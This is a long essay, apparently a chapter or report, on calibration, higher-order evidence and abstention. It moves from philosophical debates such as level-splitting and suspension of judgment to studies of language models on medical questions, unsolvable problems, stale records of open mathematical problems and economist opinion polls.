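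White also pointed out that, oddly, the evidence itself plays no part under the rule in determining what you should believe. Suppose Aisha flies lower, where pilots get the answer right 80% of the time. A second pilot, Ben, has identical readings but makes a mistake in the calculation and concludes that he is short of fuel. Under the Calibration Rule, Aisha should be 80% confident that there is enough fuel, and Ben should be 80% confident that there isn't. Both have followed the rule equally well, so good reasoning can seem not to matter.

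Christensen can reply, as he does about disagreement, that Aisha is still the more rational of the two because she made no mistake earlier on. Sliwa and Horowitz change the rule so that expected reliability determines how confident to be, while the first-order evidence determines which answer to be confident in. Ben should then be 80% confident that he has *enough* fuel. This makes good reasoning matter again, but Ben can't use the rule as advice, because he thinks the readings favor the opposite answer. At the original altitude, where *r* is 0.5, both versions of the rule give a credence of about 0.5.

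### Following the evidence anyway

Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson think that Aisha should stay confident. On their view, known as level-splitting, she should base her belief about the fuel on the gauges and maps, and her belief about her own reasoning on the altimeter. She should be nearly sure that she has enough fuel while also thinking that her evidence may well not support that confidence.

The case for level-splitting is strongest when the evidence settles the question. In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies imagines a solo pilot considering a detour over the Grand Canyon. The pilot knows the plane's range, the remaining fuel and the distances, and only has to do some mental arithmetic. Those facts entail that there is enough fuel. Learning about the altitude removes none of them, so the pilot's total evidence still entails it. If people ought to believe what their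 evidence entails, a pilot who suspends judgment breaks a rule of rationality.

You could add an exception for people who have reason to doubt their own reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that they may also have reason to doubt whether they are applying the exception correctly, so it would need an exception of its own. Ranking the rules by importance leads to the same regress. The regress can end only with a rule that no amount of self-doubt can override, and if there has to be one, it might as well be the rule that you should follow your evidence. Christensen accepts that the requirements on Aisha conflict. He thinks she can't satisfy all of them, but that lowering her confidence is still the best she can do.

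Believing something while also believing that your evidence doesn't support it is called epistemic akrasia. Horowitz argues against level-splitting by considering what else it would allow Aisha to conclude. Suppose she makes ten such calculations on ten flights at this altitude, follows her evidence each time, and is 99% confident in every answer. If her errors are independent, she can be about 90% confident that all ten answers are right. A pilot with a 50% chance of being right each time would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts, on average. Aisha could therefore conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her without ever checking how much fuel was left when she landed, which is absurd for the same reason as Elga's horse-racing case.

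Akrasia isn't always a mistake. In an example from Williamson, someone glances at a clock that has a minute hand but no markings. The hand points to 20 minutes past, and she can't quite distinguish that from 19 or 21. Suppose the right response to any such glance is a credence of 0.6 in the true position and 0.2 in each neighboring one. She should then have a credence of 0.6 in 20, but if the hand is really at 19 or 21, her evidence supports a credence of only 0.2 in 20. On average, then, she expects her evidence to support a credence of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is lower than the credence she rationally holds.

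Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that mismatches like this can be perfectly rational, and that when akrasia is a mistake, the mismatch isn't what makes it one. The two cases seem to differ because Aisha knows her readings are a very good guide to the fuel, whichever way they point, so doubt about what they support is also doubt about the fuel. With the clock, the observer can predict how the truth will differ from what the evidence supports.

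### A rule for a hundred pilots

The choice is easier for someone setting a policy. Imagine a hundred pilots at Aisha's altitude, of whom fifty have read their instruments correctly and fifty have misread them. If all of them stay 99% confident in their conclusions, their average Brier score is 0.49. If they all lower their confidence to 50%, it improves to 0.25. The fifty who reasoned well would have scored nearly 0 by ignoring the altimeter, but none of them can tell whether they are in that group.

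Schoenfield uses a similar thought to explain why both sides seem right. Someone who must leave at 10:30 and always runs late should plan to leave at 10, even though leaving at 10:30 would be the best plan for anyone who could stick to it. Likewise, following the evidence is the best plan for a pilot who carries it out perfectly, but a pilot who may not do so should plan to lower their confidence. Lasonen-Aarnio allows for something like this too, since she thinks a pilot who ignores signs of hypoxia has a bad disposition, even when the resulting belief is rational.

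People who train or instruct language models are choosing a policy for a system that often reasons badly, so the better policy is to match its confidence to its reliability, even if level-splitting is the right theory of what evidence supports. Horowitz argues against Schoenfield that the best plan may differ from one thinker to another, so no general rule follows. This is a problem for a theory of rationality, but for language models it only means that someone has to measure each model's reliability separately.

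### Repeating the sum at the same altitude

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) distinguishes evidence about whether you respond reliably to your evidence from evidence about what that evidence supports. Reliability is easier to measure in a model, as long as someone knows the right answers. Aisha can judge her own reliability from an altimeter and a statistic about other pilots. A model needs some equivalent, and the tests on specialist questions showed that its stated confidence is a poor one.

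A common substitute is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. This is a bit like Aisha redoing her sum without descending. If she gets the same result eight times, she probably hasn't made a random slip, but hypoxia could be causing the same mistake every time.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each multiple-choice question eight times. The last column of the table applies the threshold rule to the results, using the share of unanimous answers that were right as the model's credence.

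| Question set | Questions with eight matching answers | Matching answers that were wrong | A flat answer is worth it if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 59% | 13.4% | 6.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% | 4.6 |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 3.5 |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% | 0.27 |

Agreement carries some information. On MedQA, when the eight answers differed, the system looked up documents and tried again. Answers that took four rounds to reach agreement were wrong 58.2% of the time. But eight matching answers justify a credence of 0.87 on a licensing exam and only 0.21 on expert-level questions. The unanimity is the same in both cases, so the model also needs information about the type of question.

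Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. Aisha's reliability depends on whether you count all pilots, pilots at her altitude, or pilots at her altitude doing this particular sum. Wang, Wang and Yang encountered the problem when they looked for a cutoff above which answers would be safe to give. Cutoffs fitted to each question set separately worked, but they could not certify any cutoff for MedQA pooled with the medical questions from MMLU-Pro.

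They also tested whether unanimous answers would survive a challenge. The model wrote search queries to find support for other answers, then answered eight more times with the retrieved documents provided. On the three easier question sets, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, and irrelevant documents overturned 1% of the wrong ones, so the effect came from the content of the documents. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments in which models gave way when a specialist merely disagreed.

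A challenge is more informative when it changes an answer than when it doesn't. With a neutral instruction, the documents overturned about 12 of the 100 wrong MedQA answers (12.0%) and 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%). About 34% of the overturned answers had therefore been wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the answers, which is a good reason to abstain when an answer is overturned. Among the answers that survived, the error rate was still about 12.4%.

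The full method does better, because it also counts how many of the eight answers change and checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It let the system answer about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0%. But it guaranteed only that the error rate would stay under 15%, a limit that answering every unanimous question would also have met. To guarantee an error rate under 10%, the system could answer only 22% of the unanimous questions, even with extra data for setting the cutoff. All three models in the study were small, and the questions were multiple-choice, so these rates may not hold for stronger models or free-form questions.

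### What consultation does to agreement

Another option is to have several copies of a model discuss the question, as doctors might. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical questions in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, analyzed a question separately and voted. A further step summarized their analyses in a short report, which each copy read before voting again. The researchers wanted to know whether the level of agreement could show which answers a human clinician should review.

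With Qwen3-32B on 1,272 licensing-exam questions, the results were as follows.

| | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| Questions with a unanimous wrong answer | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy of the majority or final answer | 84.1% | 83.3% |

Consultation made the copies agree much more often without making them more accurate. The pattern was similar for the other two models and in Vietnamese. To measure how well agreement identified errors, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. This figure fell from 62–69% before consultation to 54–57% afterwards, when chance alone would give 50%.

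Agreement stopped being informative after consultation because dissenters gave way whether or not they were right. When the first vote was two to one, Qwen3-32B's dissenting copy switched to the majority's answer 76.4% of the time when the dissenter was wrong and 71.9% of the time when it was right. In a simulation in which only wrong dissenters switched, agreement was just as common but stayed about as informative as it had been before consultation.

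Each switch was still reasonable for the dissenter. On these split questions the majority was right 60.5% of the time and the dissenter about 28%, so a copy that switched roughly doubled its chance of being right. An equal weight theorist would recommend switching. But a clinician who sees only the second vote can't tell whether the three copies agreed from the start or were initially divided. If the system answers 80% of the questions and refers the rest to a clinician, using the first vote to choose which to refer gives an error rate of 10.2% among its answers, compared with 15.5% using the second. It is sensible to let the copies consult if that helps, but to decide what to refer from the votes they cast beforehand.

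### Models that notice a question has no answer

Every question in the medical tests had an answer, and the difficulty was telling when the model had got it wrong. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used math problems that cannot be solved, for instance because someone has removed a necessary fact. One problem is to find the value of an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. In an example of a failed abstention, a model assumes that ⊗ means addition and answers 0.

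Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They did so on only 18% to 52% of 1,000 such problems. On the rest, they either made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models often recognized the flaw anyway. When they interrupted the models partway through and asked for an answer, the models replied "I don't know" at least once in 19% to 47% of the cases that ended in an invented answer. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models did so correctly in at least 81% of those cases. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could also tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, with over 80% accuracy for most models by the end of their reasoning.

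The explanations are weak evidence, because the request for them revealed that the problem was unanswerable. The classifier shows that the model contained this information, but not that the model used it to decide what to write. There is stronger evidence that the classifier is useful in practice. When it detected a likely flaw, the researchers inserted a warning not to guess and made the model stop reasoning and answer. On a separate test set, this raised one model's abstention rate from 17% to 61% and another's from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any of the five models.

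These models may not be real-life versions of Horowitz's akratic believer, who holds a belief while thinking that the evidence doesn't support it. A model's answer, like a quiz contestant's guess, isn't necessarily a belief. The defense of akrasia also doesn't apply to them. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Aisha should keep a belief that her evidence does support, whereas nothing in the problem supports reading ⊗ as addition. On every theory of higher-order evidence described here, that answer is a mistake.

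A closer match is ordinary weakness of will, in which someone decides what would be best and then does something else. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) describe an example in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They gave the model DeepSeek-V3 a word problem about two salaries, with a stated penalty of 5 points for a wrong answer. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that the safest reply was "I don't know", and it wrote out that reply. It then added "But if forced to choose", although nothing in the prompt forced it to, and gave a wrong figure.

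### Training a model to hesitate

Mohamadi, Wang and Li suspect that ordinary training causes this habit, since it usually rewards guessing, as most tests do. Their alternative, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring behind the threshold rule as the training reward. They train a separate model for each value of L, the penalty for a wrong answer.

They tried this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested it on 2,538 hard competition problems. To see whether the models abstained on the right problems, they checked how the model trained at L = 0, which almost never abstains, did on the problems each of the others usually skipped.

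| L in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | L = 0 model's accuracy on the skipped problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

At L = 1, training nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. The model mostly skipped problems that the L = 0 model got wrong. At L = 10, it also skipped many problems that the L = 0 model could solve. This follows the rule, because an accuracy of 75.2% is well below the 91% needed to justify answering when the penalty is 10. For the same reason, a smaller model trained at L = 10 abstained on more than 99% of medical questions, where none of the models was accurate enough to reach the threshold.

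This gives a model something like the dispositions that Lasonen-Aarnio and Schoenfield describe, though its trainers must choose L in advance. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current one in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. The method also needs an answer key, so nobody can apply it to unresolved questions.

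The researchers also looked at the reasons models gave for abstaining from logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. In 59% of 44 abstentions, the model referred to time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long". In 23% it called the puzzle too hard, in 14% it had run into a contradiction, and in 5% it mentioned the number of cases it would have to check.

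The prompt had told the models to say "I don't know" if a puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if they couldn't finish within a length limit. The reasons they gave closely follow that list, so these remarks may not show self-knowledge. Models also wrote much the same things when they avoided an error as when they gave up on a puzzle that a model trained with a lower penalty usually solved. The model trained at L = 0 wrote "I think I'm stuck here" on one puzzle, and then gave a wrong answer. Training seems to have changed what the models did after writing such words more than it changed the words. A user who wants to know whether an abstention was justified would learn more from the model's record on similar questions than from the reason it gives.

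## Unsolved problems in mathematics: when the record says a question is open

A model may reason well and still give a wrong answer because its information is out of date. Until recently, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If so, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, and the Clay Mathematics Institute was offering $1 million for a proof.

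On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on the checker and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written proof checkers accepted it.

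A model trained before that date will probably answer that the Riemann hypothesis is an open problem. That was true for 160 years and is now false. The answer follows expert opinion and contains no error in reasoning.

It is easy to confuse whether a hypothesis is true with whether anyone has proved it. A model trained before the proof was published could already have been fairly confident, and right, that the hypothesis was true, but its answer to whether anyone had proved it became outdated when the proof appeared.

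### Sure of the answer and still calling it open

Imagine a number theorist in 2024 who was 95% confident that the hypothesis was true and still called it open. Was she suspending judgment?

On the simplest theory, suspending judgment means having a middling credence, say between 0.1 and 0.9. A number theorist whose credence was higher than that therefore believed the hypothesis, and "open" described the literature, not her own view. But this doesn't quite fit how number theorists behaved, because they didn't use the hypothesis as an established fact. They wrote papers whose theorems begin by assuming it, so that readers could see which results would lose their proofs if it turned out to be false.

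Raising the upper limit to 0.99 would count her as suspending judgment, but it would still exclude someone with one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery, who may be 99.9% confident of losing and still hold no belief either way until the draw. The philosopher Jane Friedman raises the same problem at the low end of the scale. If you have no evidence at all on ten unrelated claims and give each a credence of 0.5, your credence that all ten are true should be about 0.001. Yet it seems reasonable to suspend judgment about that too, so no choice of limits handles all these cases.

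Friedman herself holds that suspending judgment is an attitude towards a question. *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) argues that people inquiring into a question are suspending judgment about it, and that people suspending judgment about it are, at least in a minimal sense, inquiring into it. The number theorist was still trying to find out whether the hypothesis was true, so on this view she was suspending judgment even though her credence was 0.95. This also explains why she didn't rely on the hypothesis in her proofs.

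Suspending judgment may not be tied to inquiry as closely as Friedman claims. Someone can conclude that nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had, drop the question for good, and still have no opinion on whether the number was even. People also investigate things they already believe, as when a mathematician looks for a new proof of an old theorem. Friedman could answer that this mathematician is inquiring into a different question, such as whether a shorter proof exists, but the case of Caesar's hair is harder for her to answer.

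Matthew McGrath's *Being Neutral* (2021) distinguishes three things that Friedman conflates. An agnostic has a settled neutral attitude. Someone who suspends judgment, in McGrath's narrower sense, is putting off judging until they are better placed to do it. An inquirer is trying to find out. The three often occur together but don't have to, and different reasons support each. A decisive test result due tomorrow is a good reason to put off judging a diagnosis today, but it is not evidence against the diagnosis.

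McGrath's distinctions fit the number theorist best. She was inquiring and waiting for a proof before giving a final verdict, but she wasn't agnostic, because she leaned heavily to one side. The threshold rule gives a reason for waiting. At a credence of 0.95, a flat "yes" is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Mathematicians set the penalty far higher because a false theorem can spoil every later result that depends on it.

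Under any of these theories, a model that treats "open" as "fifty-fifty" is mistaken. Putting off judgment also makes little sense unless the model can learn more before it replies, for example by searching the web.

### A strong estimate without a proof

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers think it can't, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times, and the share who thought that P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents who had thought hard about the problem, it was 99%.

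A model that replies only that P versus NP is open leaves out most of what experts could tell the user. A better reply would add that nearly everyone who has worked on the problem expects P ≠ NP, and give the date of the poll.

However, the 88% is the share of respondents who thought P ≠ NP, not the probability they gave it. If the majority were all 99% confident and the minority all gave P ≠ NP a 10% chance, the average probability would be about 0.88. If the majority were only 70% confident and the minority gave it a 30% chance, the average would be about 0.65. The respondents were also volunteers, who may not represent the field.

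Expert confidence in an unproved claim can be misplaced, too. The Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, held for every number anyone had checked, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. This is a reason to be somewhat less than certain about a well-supported conjecture, but hardly a reason to return to a probability of 0.5.

### What the keeper of a list has read

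Anyone who calls a problem open is relying on someone's knowledge of the literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left behind and labels each one open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions, and Weil deleted the post.

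The model had done something useful, since an answer buried in an obscure journal helps almost no one. The mistake was to read "Bloom knows of no solution" as "there is no solution". A model trained on Bloom's site can make the same mistake, and its copy of the site may also be out of date.

Lists like Bloom's now feed into much larger ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a collection of 12,151 records of open problems in ten fields, drawn from 62 sources. The entries in some of those sources, such as a catalogue of open problems in quantum physics, have been checked against the literature. If the person maintaining a list has missed a paper, anyone who copies the list repeats the error.

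### How fast the record ages

Records of open problems used to go out of date slowly. In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of results produced with AI, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, compared with at most four in any earlier year.

Suppose problems go on falling at a constant rate. If 68% survive six months, then the share still open after *n* months is

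0.68^(*n*/6).

That is a loss of about 6% a month, so half the list would be gone in just under 11 months. The threshold rule then gives the penalty at which a model whose record is *n* months old should no longer risk saying "it's open" without qualification.

| Age of the record | Problems still open | A flat "it's open" is worth it if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 15 |
| 3 months | 82% | 4.7 |
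| 6 months | 68% | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 46% | 0.86 |
| 24 months | 21% | 0.27 |

A year-old record would be wrong about 54% of these problems, so a model that relied on it would be right more often if it guessed that a listed problem had been solved.

The assumption of a constant rate is weak. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved, and that the apparent proofs covered 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important. A record from 5 October was therefore much less accurate than one made two days later. The rate could fall if the problems solved so far were the easiest, or rise as models improve. If no more were solved in the second six months, a year-old record would be wrong about 32% of the 100 problems. At half the rate it would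 be wrong about 44%, and at double the rate about 69%.

The figures also apply only to widely discussed problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on about 9% of them. Less famous problems may be getting solved more slowly, but news of their solutions also takes longer to reach the lists.

A model can't work out these rates from its own training data. In no year up to the end of 2025 were more than four of the top 100 problems solved, so a model trained on text up to then would reasonably have put the chance that any given one had since been solved at a few percent. Mathematicians did no better. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a response to the October release from Tim Santens, who had thought one of the new results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".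 The proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later. Experts who were well calibrated about whether conjectures are true could still be badly wrong about how soon someone would prove them.

Since a model can't estimate how stale its record is, it should state the record's date. For example, it can say "As of mid-2025 nobody had proved it, and I can't tell whether that has changed", which remains true whatever has happened since. A model with access to a search engine should check whether the problem is still open before replying. Whoever deploys the model can also tell it today's date and that open problems are now being solved quickly.

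Records marked "proved" go out of date far less often than records marked "open", so they need much less of this caution. As djbinder puts it, a theorem stays proved. Errors do come to light, though, and OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days.

### Whether to believe that someone has solved it

A model should not discard its record that a problem is open every time a user or web page reports a solution, even though the record may be old. Such claims appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

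Some claimed proofs come with endorsements. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, told the Lean community about a proof that an expert committee in India had judged correct after an open review of more than a year. The mathematician Patrick Massot replied within minutes that people had known about the error for years. Another claim, a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

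The chance that an approved proof is right depends heavily on how often the check passes wrong ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one claimed proof in a thousand is right, and that a committee approves every right proof and a tenth of the wrong ones. A proof the committee approves then has only about a 1% chance of being right. If a formal check instead approved every right proof and one wrong proof in a million, the chance would be about 99.9%.

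Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, but if Lean itself had a flaw, they would all have got the same misleading result. So it was important that other people had written separate checkers in different programming languages. Two of these checkers also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

A model trained in 2025 that is told of the proof should therefore consider, or look up, how the proof has been checked. If it has only a user's word, it should say that the problem was open when its training ended, that most such announcements have been mistaken, and that it can't rule this one out. If it finds the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, it should accept the proof.

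### AbstentionBench

Most research on abstention treats an unsolved problem as a question that a model should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and includes answerable ones to catch models that abstain too readily. It sorts the questions into six scenarios. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abstained.

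| Scenario | Example | Llama 3.1 8B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of a TV series? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
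| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

A question belongs in the first group if it has no "documented, commonly agreed-upon answer" and more detail would not make it answerable. This group includes a set of unsolved problems. By this definition, whether a question is unanswerable depends on the recorded consensus. The definition also groups questions that nobody can answer today, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics, with unsolved problems, which someone may settle simply by thinking about them.

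The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long superseded. They did best where the answer was unknown, with nearly perfect scores on a small dataset called Known Unknowns, but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all details about the patient. Scores varied widely between datasets, and larger versions of Llama did hardly better than smaller ones.

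Llama 3.1 8B scored better on stale questions than on unknown ones, even though a model can't see what has happened since its training. However, models that were more accurate on FreshQA, one set of changing facts, tended to abstain on it less. The answer to a question about a current audience score obviously changes, but a question about an unsolved problem gives no hint that its answer might. To find stale questions in FreshQA, the researchers compared a version from October 2024 with one from December and marked the answers that had changed. They did nothing comparable for unsolved problems. The question of whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis is now stale for any model trained before 20 November 2026.

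#### The drop after reasoning training

AbstentionBench is best known for finding that training a model to reason at length made it abstain 24% less on average. This figure comes from comparing each of two models with the model it was built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81% | 46% |
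| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built from it | 80% | 43% |

Both reasoning models became slightly more accurate but abstained much less often, with drops of 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. In a question about how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, s1.1's reasoning mentioned that the ladder's length wasn't given and tried several lengths, but the model still chose one of the listed answers.

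Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning training always has this effect. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons at length, abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, about as often as the ordinary models, though nobody outside OpenAI could compare it with a version that lacked the training. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that abstention falls because the training rewards only answers that can be verified as correct. They tested this on Tülu, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards, but only by one or two points.

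Later work strengthens the case for the general pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who took a small sample of the same questions. The models usually needed no more than the first quarter of their reasoning to detect that something was missing, so most of it was wasted. When the researchers trained four models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

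The fault seems easy to correct, at least in small models. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested three Qwen3 models, which abstained on only 47% to 54% of unanswerable questions. Adding two sentences that told the models to answer answerable questions and abstain on the rest raised this to between 70% and 79%. Li and Gu then trained each model to behave the same way without those sentences. The training used a single question, which asked the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. After ten training steps, the two larger models abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell by about three points.

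Almost all of Li and Gu's unanswerable questions lack a piece of information, whereas an unsolved problem is fully stated and lacks only a proof. Further reasoning may produce a proof, but it can't supply missing information. A model that has learned to stop as soon as it sees a difficulty might therefore do better on questions with missing information and worse on unsolved problems. Neither Li and Gu nor Tsvilodub and colleagues tested for this.

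#### What the labels reward

Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge to score tens of thousands of replies. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. They instructed it to count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention and to ignore whether the answer was accurate. They also gave it a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label might be wrong.

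Suppose the set of unsolved problems had included the question "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" The table shows how the judge would probably mark five replies if it followed its instructions, and the Brier score (lower is better) each would earn now that the answer is known to be yes.

| Reply | Likely mark | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows." | Pass | None, as it gives no estimate |
| "It's unproved, but about 95% likely." | Pass | 0.0025 |
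| "It's unproved, and the chances are even." | Pass | 0.25 |
| "It's unproved, and about 95% likely to be false." | Pass | 0.9025 |
| "Yes. Alpöge proved it in November 2026." | Fail | 0 |

So under these labels, a reply that says the question is unsettled passes, however good or bad its estimate is. When the record is out of date, the only reply that fails is one that correctly says the question has been settled. Training a model on these labels today would therefore teach it to deny recent proofs.

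The simplest fix is to date each label and check it again before every use, as FreshQA does. A fuller fix would also ask the model for a credence and score it once someone settles the question. The wave of solutions in 2026 makes this practical. Researchers could ask a model trained in 2025 for its credences in conjectures that were open at the time, and compare them with the proofs and counterexamples that have appeared since. This would test calibration directly, but the sample would favor problems that turned out to be solvable, so good calibration on it might not extend to those that are still open.

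Other researchers already score unsolved problems in the opposite way. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a test in which a model earns credit only if it proves or disproves an open conjecture and Lean accepts the proof. A model that always abstained would do very well on AbstentionBench's unsolved problems but score zero on this test. *OpenFrontiers* found that models could solve some of a similar set of 200 problems but tended to give up before making real progress.

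Attempting a proof also carries the risk that the model will claim success when it has failed. One part of the MathArena platform, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), measures this by asking models to prove claims, such as conjectures, that recent papers have refuted. Since any supposed proof of a false claim must be wrong, a judge only has to check whether the model says it has one. A model can avoid the mistake by rejecting the claim or admitting that it couldn't prove it.

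Instead of guessing or giving up, a model with a proof checker can try the problem and announce a result only if the checker accepts the proof. A failed attempt then uses computing time but misleads nobody. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000. Only 42% of those results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A checker can't confirm that match, so experts in number theory had to vet Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

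## A panel of economists: reporting opinion when experts are divided

Economists have no equivalent of a proof checker. Whether a tariff shrank a trade deficit depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe, so economists may still disagree decades later. Often the most useful thing a model can do is report what economists think, which regular surveys record.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), has published polls of leading economists since 2011. It regularly polls more than 80 economists across its US and European panels, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. A separate panel covers finance. The organizers, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Ever wish you could commission a quick poll of economic experts*, say the US panel's members are senior professors at elite universities and include Democrats,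 Republicans and independents.

Each economist reads a statement, votes on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. The Center publishes the votes under the economists' names, so anyone can see how divided the panel is instead of guessing from economists' writing.

The panel is hardly divided on some questions. *So, where do economists agree?* (2012) reports that when the Center asked whether a gold standard would improve prices and employment for the average American, no panelist agreed or was uncertain. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl analyzed the panel's answers and found significant consensus on many policy issues, according to the Chicago Maroon.

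Other polls are harder to summarize. In its late 2025 poll *AI and Growth*, the Clark Center asked whether adopting AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person over the next ten years. In the US results, weighted by confidence, 4% strongly agreed, 42% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed.

### What a vote means

A panelist can decline to take a side in two ways, according to a statement by the organizers reproduced in *Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011). Economists who know the topic but find the evidence ambiguous vote "uncertain", while those who feel too far from the topic to judge vote "no opinion". The survey about the Mars rock had a single "neutral" option that could cover both.

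A model that reports a poll should distinguish "uncertain" votes from "no opinion" votes. If many specialists vote "uncertain", that is evidence that the question is open, whereas many "no opinion" votes may only mean that the organizers asked the wrong economists.

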